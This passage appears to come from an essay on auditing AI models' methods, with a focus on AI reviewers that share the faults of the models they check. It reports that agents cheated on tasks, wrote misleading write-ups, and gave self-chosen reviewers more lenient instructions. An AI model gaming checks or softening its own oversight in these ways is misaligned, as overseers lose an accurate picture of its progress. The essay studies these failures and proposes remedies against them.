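The auditor can respond by making the test resemble real work, using the records of completed research projects that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. The agent sees only the early records and has to say what to do next. The task is open-ended for the agent, but the auditor knows which possible next steps turned out well. Because a good decision can turn out badly, the auditor would need many projects. Each project has to be recent or private enough that the agent hasn't read how it ended, and the agent may still suspect a test.

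Philosophy has very few such cases. Carlsmith points out that some questions about alignment, such as how well one AI can help people oversee another, began as pure theory and became testable as models improved. An auditor could record a model's conclusions about questions that are untestable today and check them if tests become possible. Some answers might come in time to be useful, though probably not those about which beings matter morally.

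### Auditors with the same fault

People can't read everything AI agents produce, so other AI systems will probably do much of the auditing. An AI auditor could have the same faulty method as the model it examines, and models are known to grade similar models generously.

Redwood Research's post describes how AI reviewers fail in practice. A separate copy of the model, told to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work, gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder ones, reviewers sometimes believed from the write-up that an agent had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when they had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating. They were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for. Agents that chose their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made them more lenient. The reviewers' marks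 could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated achieved less but looked better.

This evidence is mostly one person's experience with two models that are no longer the newest. According to the post, there is about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like these, but something similar will very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree, which are the tasks that most need an audit of method.

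Several of these failures have ordinary remedies. The developer can choose the reviewer instead of letting the agent do so, and can give the reviewer the raw work without the write-up. Using an unrelated model as the reviewer may help with shared faults, if it is good enough at the task. Telling the reviewer what to look for also helps, but only with faults that somebody already suspects.

Another remedy is to prefer audits that need little judgment from the auditor. A checker only has to compare two letters to see that a model answered B when the correct answer was A, or that it changed its answer when the options were swapped. Even a checker with the same bad habits as the model can do that. Deciding whether a page of moral reasoning deals properly with a conflict between duties is much harder. *MoReBench* makes this easier by dividing the marking into small questions, and it reports a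 test of the AI marker against human experts on 7,176 of them. On a measure where perfect agreement scores 100, the marker scored about 76 on the group of responses where it did worst.

Even a mechanical comparison depends on which questions someone chose. A model that shares the fault could write a thousand test questions and mark them all correctly without including one where the fault would change the answer. If an auditor has only a few hours of help from a person or an unrelated model, that time is probably best spent writing the questions.
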